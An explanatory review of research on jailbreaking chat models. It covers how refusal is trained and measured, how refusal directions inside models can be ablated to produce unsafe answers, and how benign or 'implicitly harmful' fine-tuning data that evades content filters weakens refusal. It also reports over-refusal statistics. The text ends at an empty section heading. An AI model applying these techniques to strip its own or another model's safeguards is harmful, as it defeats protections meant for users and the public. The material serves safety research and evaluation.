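# Jailbreaks that use harmless training data or implicit references

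## How chat models are taught to refuse and how refusal is measured

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a chat model to give help that its developer trained it to withhold. Most published jailbreaks are prompts, such as a role-play, a string of odd characters after the request, or a translation into a language with little training data. Others retrain the model on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. Even extra training on harmless data, such as everyday instructions, may lead a model to answer requests it used to refuse. Without any retraining, a model may also answer a harmful request that never names the harmful thing, so that the model has to infer the meaning from context or general knowledge.

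Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, give an example of harmless training data removing a refusal. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, how to rob a bank, and it declined. They then trained it briefly on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions with answers, and it answered the same request with the opening of a plan. The same amount of training on school-level maths problems left the refusal in place, and neither dataset presents bank robbery as acceptable.

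### From text predictor to chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each vector, with every layer using information from that token and the tokens before it. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a stop token.

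Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in huge amounts of unlabelled text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. Post-training teaches it to do both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, described three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. The developers then train a separate reward model on human preferences between answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter method that trains the model directly on pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, without reinforcement learning.

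Few developers publish the data they use in these stages. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources for its Instruct model. About 110,000 of the roughly 2.15 million prompts in supervised fine-tuning (roughly 5%) come from three safety collections. In the preference stage, the share is about 10% (27,000 of 260,000). A final round of reinforcement learning uses chat, maths and code.

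Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version at each stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The share of unsafe answers was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end. On a second test set, AILuminate, the shares were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. Imitating example answers therefore produced nearly all of the reduction, and preference training reversed a little of it. The Instruct model had gone through supervised fine-tuning twice, because its developers started from a sister model already trained to reason step by step. Customers also use supervised fine-tuning to adapt a finished model.

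### What a refusal example looks like, and its price

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse to give pancake recipes, a harmless stand-in for dangerous requests. A training pair would consist of the request "How do I make pancakes?" and a target answer that politely declines. In preference training, the same request would come with a polite refusal marked as chosen and a recipe marked as rejected.

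Researchers make real pairs in much the same way. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 hostile questions from a public dataset, had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of them refusals, and checked the replies by hand. They mixed varying numbers of these pairs into 20,000 general instructions and trained LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, on each mix. Adding a few hundred pairs, about 3% of the mix, made the model substantially safer without significantly reducing its general ability on standard benchmarks.

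Training on too many pairs made the models decline harmless questions that look like harmful ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?" This problem is called over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to wording that a model comes to associate with refusal because it occurs in the harmful training examples. Examples include "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are all routine in database programming. The pancake model might similarly refuse a question about a flat tyre if enough of its refusals had involved the word "flat".

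So adding refusals to the training data reduces harmful answers but increases needless refusals. This trade-off is much weaker across finished models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both failures in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, which tests models on harmless requests that sound risky and on some toxic ones, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the toxic ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, both rates were under 1%. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. A refusal rate alone is therefore poor evidence of safety, and evaluations of a defence that lowers harmful compliance should also report its over-refusal.

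### The chat template

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A set of fixed tokens, called the chat template, marks where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's begins. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) point out in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that both instruction-following and safety training are closely tied to this template.

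The last token of the full prompt comes just before the answer. The vector at that point determines the answer's first token, which in practice often settles whether the model refuses. The last token of the user's request comes slightly earlier, and by then the model has processed the whole request. Researchers read one internal direction at the request's last token, for whether the request is harmful, and another at the prompt's last token, for whether the model will refuse it.

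### Fine-tuning, and who can do it

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write each example as a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user message *u* and a target answer *a*. Training looks for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

−Σ log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ),

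where the sum runs over the examples in the dataset. In words, the procedure makes the target answers as probable as it can. Requests outside the dataset do not enter the sum. If it contains no refusals, nothing in the objective holds the old refusals in place.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a now very common method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to the layers. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. Freezing the original weights does not guarantee that refusal is preserved, since the model that answered the bank-robbery request had been trained with LoRA.

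Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Some vendors of closed models have sold fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads a dataset and can use the trained model but not see its weights. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI has since moved to close that service. Vendors can screen the uploaded data, most obviously with a content moderation filter that looks for harmful text.

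Here, "benign" data contain no harmful requests or harmful answers, so a content filter would not flag them. The term describes only the text, not the effect of training on it or the intent of the person who assembled it. Qi and colleagues distinguished ordinary datasets such as Alpaca from "implicitly harmful" ones, which are written to weaken refusal without containing anything toxic. Both kinds would pass a review that checked the content of each example.

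### Changed weights or changed wording

Benign fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not the test request, whereas an implicit reference changes only the request's wording. For example, a user with only a chat window could ask the pancake model how to make "the thing people toss in a pan on Shrove Tuesday".

The two kinds of attack call for different comparisons. A study of fine-tuning has to test a model on the same requests before and after fine-tuning, because models differ widely in how often they comply to begin with. Cao and colleagues found that before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests and Ministral-8B with 24.3%. A study of implicit references has to compare the veiled request with the plain one on a single model, and whoever scores the answers must know what the veiled request meant. If it alluded to a recipe by mentioning Shrove Tuesday,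 for example, a reply about the day's customs would not be a refusal, but it would not provide the recipe either.

### Who decides that an answer counts

Two measures are common in this literature. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful test requests for which a model gives the requested help. Attack success rate is the share for which an attack is judged to have worked. Both depend on a judge, the rule or model that labels the answers.

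The oldest kind of judge checks an answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot provide" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The newer kind is a second language model that reads the request and answer together. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring scheme, gives refusals a zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are. Cao and colleagues had two models sort answers into refusals, deflections (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text, and the models agreed on compliance in 98.7% of cases.

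The methods can give very different results. In a hypothetical example, someone sends the pancake model 100 differently worded requests for a recipe and collects one answer to each.

| Answer | Number | Phrase list | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, nothing else | 52 | failure | failure |
| "I'm sorry, but", then a full recipe | 3 | failure | success |
| History of the pancake, no recipe | 15 | success | failure |
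| Garbled text | 10 | success | failure |
| Usable recipe | 20 | success | success |
| **Success rate** | 100 | **45%** | **23%** |

In practice, the gap between the two measures can be wider. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% when measured by a phrase list and 2.7% when measured by a model judge. Of 50 selected answers from one target model, 31 were only the request translated back into English.

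Model judges also make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared the verdicts of six common judges with human labels on 400 answers. The best, JADES, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT matched the labels 89.5% of the time.

Such errors distort the measured rate most when true success is rare, as it normally is for a well-trained model. If α is the true rate, the expected measured rate is TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true rate of 2% is measured as about 12%, while a true rate of 60% is measured as 58%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula and adds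 that a judge's error rates can differ from one model to another. Two equally safe models may then get different scores. The same problem could affect comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning, which often changes the style of its answers.

### Test sets

The harmful requests mostly come from a few public collections, most commonly AdvBench and HarmBench. StrongREJECT contains 313 requests, and Qi and colleagues wrote 330, 30 for each of eleven categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. XSTest tests for over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

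Some requests labeled "harmful" are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 such requests, which included a question about how adult websites structure their subscriptions. They considered only one of the ten prompts under political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. On a set like that, a model that has only become more willing to answer harmless requests appears less safe.

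### One attempt or many

An attack success rate is usually the share of requests that succeed, and many studies count a request as successful if any one of several answers succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If the pancake model gives the recipe in 5% of its answers, the chance of getting it at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A model with a 64% attack success rate within 20 attempts may therefore refuse 19 times out of 20, whereas a model with a 64% rate on the first attempt complies most of the time.

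The success rate over repeated attempts cannot be calculated from the average rate for a single attempt alone, because it depends on how successes are spread across requests. A model that answers every request 5% of the time reaches 64% in 20 attempts. A model that always answers one request in twenty and never answers the rest also averages 5%, but stays at 5% after any number of attempts. Repetition also increases the effect of the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly passes 2% of failed answers, independently each time, 20 failed answers will produce at least one false success about a third of the time. Angell and colleagues address this part of the problem by reporting two scores over ten answers, the mean, which they call the jailbreak's strength, and the maximum, which they call its success.

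Someone with unlimited tries needs only one success, so a low success rate per attempt offers little protection. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests a hundred times. They found at least one success for every request using the phrase list, for half of the requests using the model judge, and for about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 answers per request and more random output, and reached a success rate of 83% without a jailbreak. Most of the published jailbreaks they compared this with had scored below 60% on the same model, though under a slightly different judge.

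## How refusal is represented inside a model

A chat model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers for each token. This vector is called the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to it instead of replacing it. Many properties of a text, such as its language or sentiment, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. The further a vector extends along one of these directions, the stronger the property. Refusal appears to work this way too, although researchers disagree about how many directions it involves.

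### A direction from two averages

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal direction by comparing averages. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the chat-template tokens that follow the instruction. At a given layer and token position, the direction is the difference between the two means:

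r = (1/|H|) Σ x(h) − (1/|B|) Σ x(b),

where H is the set of harmful instructions, B is the set of harmless ones, and x(h) and x(b) are the vectors that the model produces for them. Each combination of layer and position has its own r. The researchers kept the one that, on a separate set of instructions, affected refusal most while changing other behaviour little.

A toy version of the pancake model, with only two numbers per token, shows the arithmetic. Two pancake requests produce the vectors (5, 4) and (7, 6), whose mean is (6, 5). Two requests about bicycles produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), whose mean is (2, 2). The difference between the means, r, is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the unit vector along r is (0.8, 0.6). A new pancake request at (7, 4) has a component of 7 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 8 along r. Subtracting that component leaves (0.6, −0.8), which has no component along r. Adding r to the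 bicycle request at (1, 3) moves it to (5, 6) and raises its component from 2.6 to 7.6, close to the pancake average of 7.8.

Arditi and colleagues tried both changes on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the component made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

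Arditi and colleagues could therefore turn refusal off or on with one direction in every model they tried, but it is less certain what that direction represents. They called their work an existence proof and warned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger". In their comparison, the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and answered nearly all of the harmless ones, so any difference between the averages could reflect either the content of the request or the coming refusal.

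### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They checked whether the vectors for these exceptions were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for answered harmless ones.

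At the last token of the user's request, the vectors grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered still lay near the other harmful ones. At the last token of the full prompt, after the rest of the chat template, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, so the same request lay near the harmless requests that the model answered. The template seems to matter for this second grouping. Zhao and colleagues examined these two positions after noticing that models refused much less often when the template tokens after the request were missing.

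The difference of means at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the end of the template gives a refusal direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates cannot distinguish the two. The researchers therefore designed a test in which they should have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The unaltered model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left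 it at "No". For a harmful request, where the correct answer was "Certainly", adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". The refusal direction therefore favoured "No" even when "No" meant that the request was safe.

A commenter on Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction might mostly encode the words of refusal. They added that when the altered model was not told to choose between two words, it sometimes declined to answer and sometimes said something like "No". The test is therefore good evidence that the two directions differ, but it doesn't show whether a model has any general concept of declining.

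### From recognition to refusal

If a model represents harm at one token and refusal at a later one, some part of the network has to connect the two. Each layer has two parts that could do this. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured both parts in 18 base models and the chat models made from them, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters. For recognition, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only the output of one part of one layer. For refusal, they converted the residual stream at each stage into scores z for the next token, as though the network ended there, and computed

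S = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c),

where the first sum runs over tokens typical of refusals and the second over tokens typical of compliance. The change in S across an MLP shows how far that MLP pushes the model towards refusing. If it raises S by 3 on the average harmful prompt and by 0.5 on the average harmless one, its harm-specific contribution is 2.5.

In all 36 models, harmfulness was easier to detect in attention outputs than in MLP outputs, especially in the early layers. The MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did in all 18 chat models, mostly near the end of the network. Altering attention in earlier layers shifted the refusal score, and restoring the original outputs of the later MLPs removed much of that shift. This suggests that the early signal affects refusal partly through the late MLPs.

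Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve their performance. But the MLPs' harm-specific push towards refusal was stronger after post-training in all 18 pairs of base and chat models. The median share of the MLPs' positive contributions that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. Reading next-token scores from a middle layer is a rough method that may understate what happens there, but the researchers used it both before and after post-training, so this weakness alone would not explain the rise. A more serious concern is that only the chat models received a chat template. When Weng and colleagues gave both models identical input in six of the pairs, the stronger push remained, but its distribution across layers varied.

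They also studied six models that reason in writing before they answer. Probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs pushed only weakly towards refusal until the answer was about to begin. The median push then rose to 16.8, compared with 13.9 when reasoning was switched off.

#### A case with several languages

Many models refuse a request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for the cause in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. Most layers of this mixture-of-experts model contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

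The researchers translated harmful requests and harmless counterparts into six languages and computed a harmfulness direction for each language. In layer 11 of 19, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which had similarities of about 0.95 with one another. The uneven refusals are therefore probably not due to a failure to detect harm, although the English signal was stronger.

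The difference between refusals and compliant answers was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction in every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. It was concentrated in the late layers, with its length growing from 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in the last layer. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in layer 11, but hardly at all by the end. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this divergence may explain why a model refuses in one language but not in another.

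The two directions are nevertheless connected. Adding the harmfulness direction in a middle layer for a single pass through the network increased refusal, but the increase faded within about two layers. Adding it again for every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. In this model, then, refusal built up during generation. The researchers did not test this part of their account on a second reasoning model.

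#### Which information refusal depends on

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether a model's refusals draw on everything it uses to judge whether an action is wrong. The experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgments. It ran the model on one request in a pair while replacing part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from the other. If the refusal signal changes, it depends on that part.

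The replacement covered one direction associated with moral content at first, then up to 16. The table shows what share of a full replacement's effect each partial replacement reproduced.

| Moral directions replaced | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

As the replacement widened, moral judgment drew on more of the moral content, while refusal levelled off at about a quarter. A single harm direction accounted for 0.33 of the effect on refusal. This suggests that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and use little of the other moral information available.

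The result is tentative because the 95% confidence interval for the gap between judgment and refusal (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero, and because OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one set. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, replacing moral content had nearly the same effect on refusal (0.85) as on judgment (0.79). The result for a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, was unclear, with 19 pairs. Models therefore seem to differ in how much of their moral information they use when refusing.

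Reblitz-Richardson also compared OLMo before and after post-training. The moral directions had settled by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated them by only about 40 degrees. But the refusal direction had a cosine of just 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, about twice the level expected by chance. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that post-training mainly strengthens refusal. But post-training may also change how strongly harmfulness affects the model's behaviour. In *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on LessWrong, harmfulness directions taken from late pretraining had only a modest effect on the finished chat model, while those from post-training had a much larger effect.

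### One direction, a cone or several

Experiments by Arditi and colleagues support the claim that one direction is enough to control refusal. Other directions might also control it, so the experiments do not establish that refusal is a single direction, though people often read them that way.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions. Instead of averaging vectors, they used optimisation to find directions that had the desired effects on refusal when added or removed. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction worked. Such a region is a cone,

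{λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0},

where the vectors b₁ to b_N are at right angles to one another. In two dimensions this is the wedge between two arrows. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the directions inside a cone worked poorly as its dimension rose.

The directions in a cone could all affect the same mechanism, even if they are at right angles to each other, so a cone does not by itself prove that there are several mechanisms. Removing one direction weakened another at a right angle to it in later layers, because those layers combine their inputs in non-linear ways. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other as strong as before in every layer.

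They still found several independent directions that controlled refusal, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together suppressed refusal better than removing the mean-difference direction. To test whether the model uses such directions in practice, the researchers searched for text that would weaken one of the new directions when added to a request. They found such text, and it led to harmful answers 36% of the time. Ordinary requests may not have this effect. The optimiser also used the same target answers throughout, many of them produced using the original refusal direction, which limits how different the mechanisms could be.

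#### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests that are not dangerous, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a mean-difference direction for each of 11 sets of requests that models decline, about half of which concerned safety or content policy. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles. The safety-related directions resembled one another more than they resembled the rest, which is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are fairly consistent across categories of risk.

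Although the directions differed in angle, they had much the same effect when added. Each made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. The similarity means little at that strength, because any strong enough push towards refusal would make the model refuse nearly everything. But refusals of harmful and harmless requests also rose together at lower strengths, so no direction improved safety without increasing over-refusal. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. A direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and one from questions that treated the model as a person produced reminders that the model was not human.

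Removing the directions revealed a larger difference. On a test set covering all the categories, removing a single-category direction eliminated at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction computed from all 11 sets eliminated 81%. The gap was smaller in an older Qwen model, where removing the best single-category direction eliminated 74% of refusals and removing the combined one eliminated 87%.

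Joad and colleagues then broke the directions down with sparse autoencoders, networks that express a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They found a small set of features shared by all the kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one subject or style. This would explain why adding any of the directions causes refusal, but the wording of the refusal depends on which one is added.

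Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested the effect on wording more directly. They asked Gemma questions about its hidden instructions, which it already declined to answer, while adding a direction computed from harmful requests. Gemma still declined most of them, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. A random direction of the same size produced no such rise.

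They also argue that the mean-difference direction is a mixture of components, partly because its cosine with a direction they obtained from a classifier was only 0.68. But both directions came from the same contrast between harmful and neutral prompts. With ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, two methods could disagree that much even if there were only one component. For the same reason, a moderate cosine between the directions for two kinds of refusal is weak evidence of separate mechanisms unless interventions also distinguish them.

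The experimental results conflict less than the paper titles suggest. A single direction can control refusal because different kinds of refusal share a large common component, and other directions can control it too. "The refusal direction" is a useful name for the difference-of-means estimate of that common component. Even a complete list of such directions would not fully explain refusal, because a separate direction for the assistant's persona also affected whether refusal appeared in the answer in two models studied by Zhong and Li (2026) in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*.

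### What a probe can show

Claims that a model "recognises" harm usually rest on probes. A typical probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and compares it with a threshold. In the toy model, a probe that labels a request as being about pancakes whenever the vector's component along r exceeds 5.3 would classify all the examples correctly. It would be just as accurate if no later layer used that component. A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

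Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, found that harmful and harmless requests can be distinguishable at a layer that has little effect on refusal. They studied models that take spoken requests, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni. At every layer they tested in its language model, they could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. They then removed the separating direction from one layer at a time and measured the change in the model's leaning towards a refusal as its first word. Removal at layer 16 lowered this score by 7.10, but removal at layer 8 lowered it by only 0.10. Similarly, after benign fine-tuning, a model may no longer act on information about harmfulness that a probe can still detect.

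A probe may also detect something other than harmfulness. Foo and Lee wrote their harmless requests from templates, while the harmful ones had more natural wording, so a classifier could partly rely on sentence form. When they recomputed the layer 16 direction using naturally worded harmless requests, the effect of removing it fell from 7.10 to 1.79. A probe can also fail when the information is present, if it is in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

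Interventions give better evidence that a model uses these directions, but their results can also be hard to interpret. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the refusal score by 6.01. Foo and Lee suggest that later layers may compensate when only one layer is changed. If so, the small effect at layer 8 would not prove that the layer is unimportant. They could not confirm this because layer 15 has a large effect on its own.

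A shift in the first word also does not always change the rest of the answer. Foo and Lee lowered the refusal score by similar amounts in four models. This turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% and 10% in two others, and none in DeSTA2.5. A direction may also accompany refusal closely without controlling it. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan added the direction that separated refusals from compliant answers at the output, and the model refused in at most one of five trials. Adding the harmfulness direction from the middle layers reliably produced refusals.

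## How ordinary harmless training data weaken refusal

Most of the fine-tuning experiments that Qi and colleagues published in 2023 were deliberate attacks, but one set had no attacker. In that set, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two similar public datasets that developers commonly used to make models more helpful. They also attached an image encoder to Llama 2 and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a third such dataset, which contains questions about images.

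After one pass through each dataset, both models gave more harmful answers to the 330 test requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated 5 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
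| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers used before and after training. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the rate to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama 2. Ordinary data weakened refusal much less, but a well-meaning developer may not notice the change. Qi and colleagues imagine someone who turns a chat model into a tutor for high-school students and assumes it will still refuse harmful requests, without testing it again.

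Refusal weakened most for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less thoroughly, or that the difference comes from pretraining. The test requests may also explain part of the difference, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that some political prompts labelled as harmful in another test set were harmless.

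Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the overall effect without testing either. The models might have forgotten their safety training, as neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones. Or training for helpfulness might work against training for harmlessness.

### The same effect in newer models

The largest measurement so far is the November 2026 study by Cao and colleagues, which covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three of its five datasets are instruction-style, namely Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming requests). The other two, GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions), each train one narrow task. The researchers trained every model with LoRA on 1,600 examples from each dataset and repeated each run with three random seeds, which fix random choices such as the order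 of the examples. They also ran training that updated all the parameters of two of the models on the instruction-style datasets.

Refusal counted as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. That share would have been lower with more task-style datasets, so it does not estimate how often fine-tuning weakens refusal in practice. The rates for individual datasets are more informative. The next table shows harmful compliance in per cent, using the median of the three seeds.

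| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 47.2 | 44.1 | 38.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 25.7 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 78.5 | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 20.1 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 20.5 | 37.8 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 21.5 | 18.1 | 13.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
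| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 16.0 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 19.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.7 | 81.2 | 68.8 | 78.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, full | 3.1 | 44.4 | 49.3 | 61.1 | – | – |

The instruction-style datasets raised harmful compliance in every model, by at least 2 points even in runs that fell short of the 10-point threshold. Excluding the mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the median rise with LoRA was 22 points for Alpaca, 22 for Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. The task-style datasets mostly changed compliance by only a few points, and it fell slightly in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points, much more than Code-Alpaca did.

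It is still unclear why the two kinds of data differ so much. An instruction dataset may train a model to start answering almost any open-ended request straight away, and harmful test requests are mostly open-ended too. Maths problems resemble those requests less. But this would not explain why maths problems had such a strong effect on OLMo-2-13B.

Harmless training data also weakened refusal in larger models. All nine instruction-style versions of Qwen3-32B passed the 10-point threshold, although the rises were smaller than in Qwen3-8B. A model's initial refusal rate doesn't reliably predict how much training will weaken its refusal. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training, but training on Alpaca raised the rate to 47.2% in the Llama model and 19.4% in the Qwen model.

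#### Full training, random seeds and speed

Training all the weights weakened refusal more than LoRA did. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the middle rate after Alpaca was 81.2% with full training and 47.2% with LoRA. The two methods used different learning rates, so the number of trainable weights may not be the only cause. The fully trained models wrote less fluent answers, and the two judges agreed less often about them (93.3% of the time), so their rates are less certain.

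Changing only the random seed could make a large difference to harmful compliance. The rate varied by a median of 5 percentage points between the three seeds, but for Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on Code-Alpaca it ranged from 10.1% to 35.8%. For four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, refusal counted as weakened with some seeds and not with others. A developer who finds one fine-tuned model's refusals intact can't assume the same for the next run on the same data. If a study compares two datasets with one run each, any difference it finds may be due to chance.

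Much of the loss of refusal came early in training. Cao and colleagues tested one seed of each LoRA run several times during training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 200 examples, 18 after 400 and 22 by the end. Throughout training, a probe could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which is evidence against the idea that the models had lost this distinction.

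The researchers left DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B out of their main comparison. This model reasons in writing before it answers, and its final answers already complied with 44% of harmful requests before training. After training on instruction-style data, it almost stopped reasoning. The judges were then rating direct answers instead of the ends of chains of reasoning, so a change in the compliance rate could not isolate the effect on refusal.

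#### Other languages and speech

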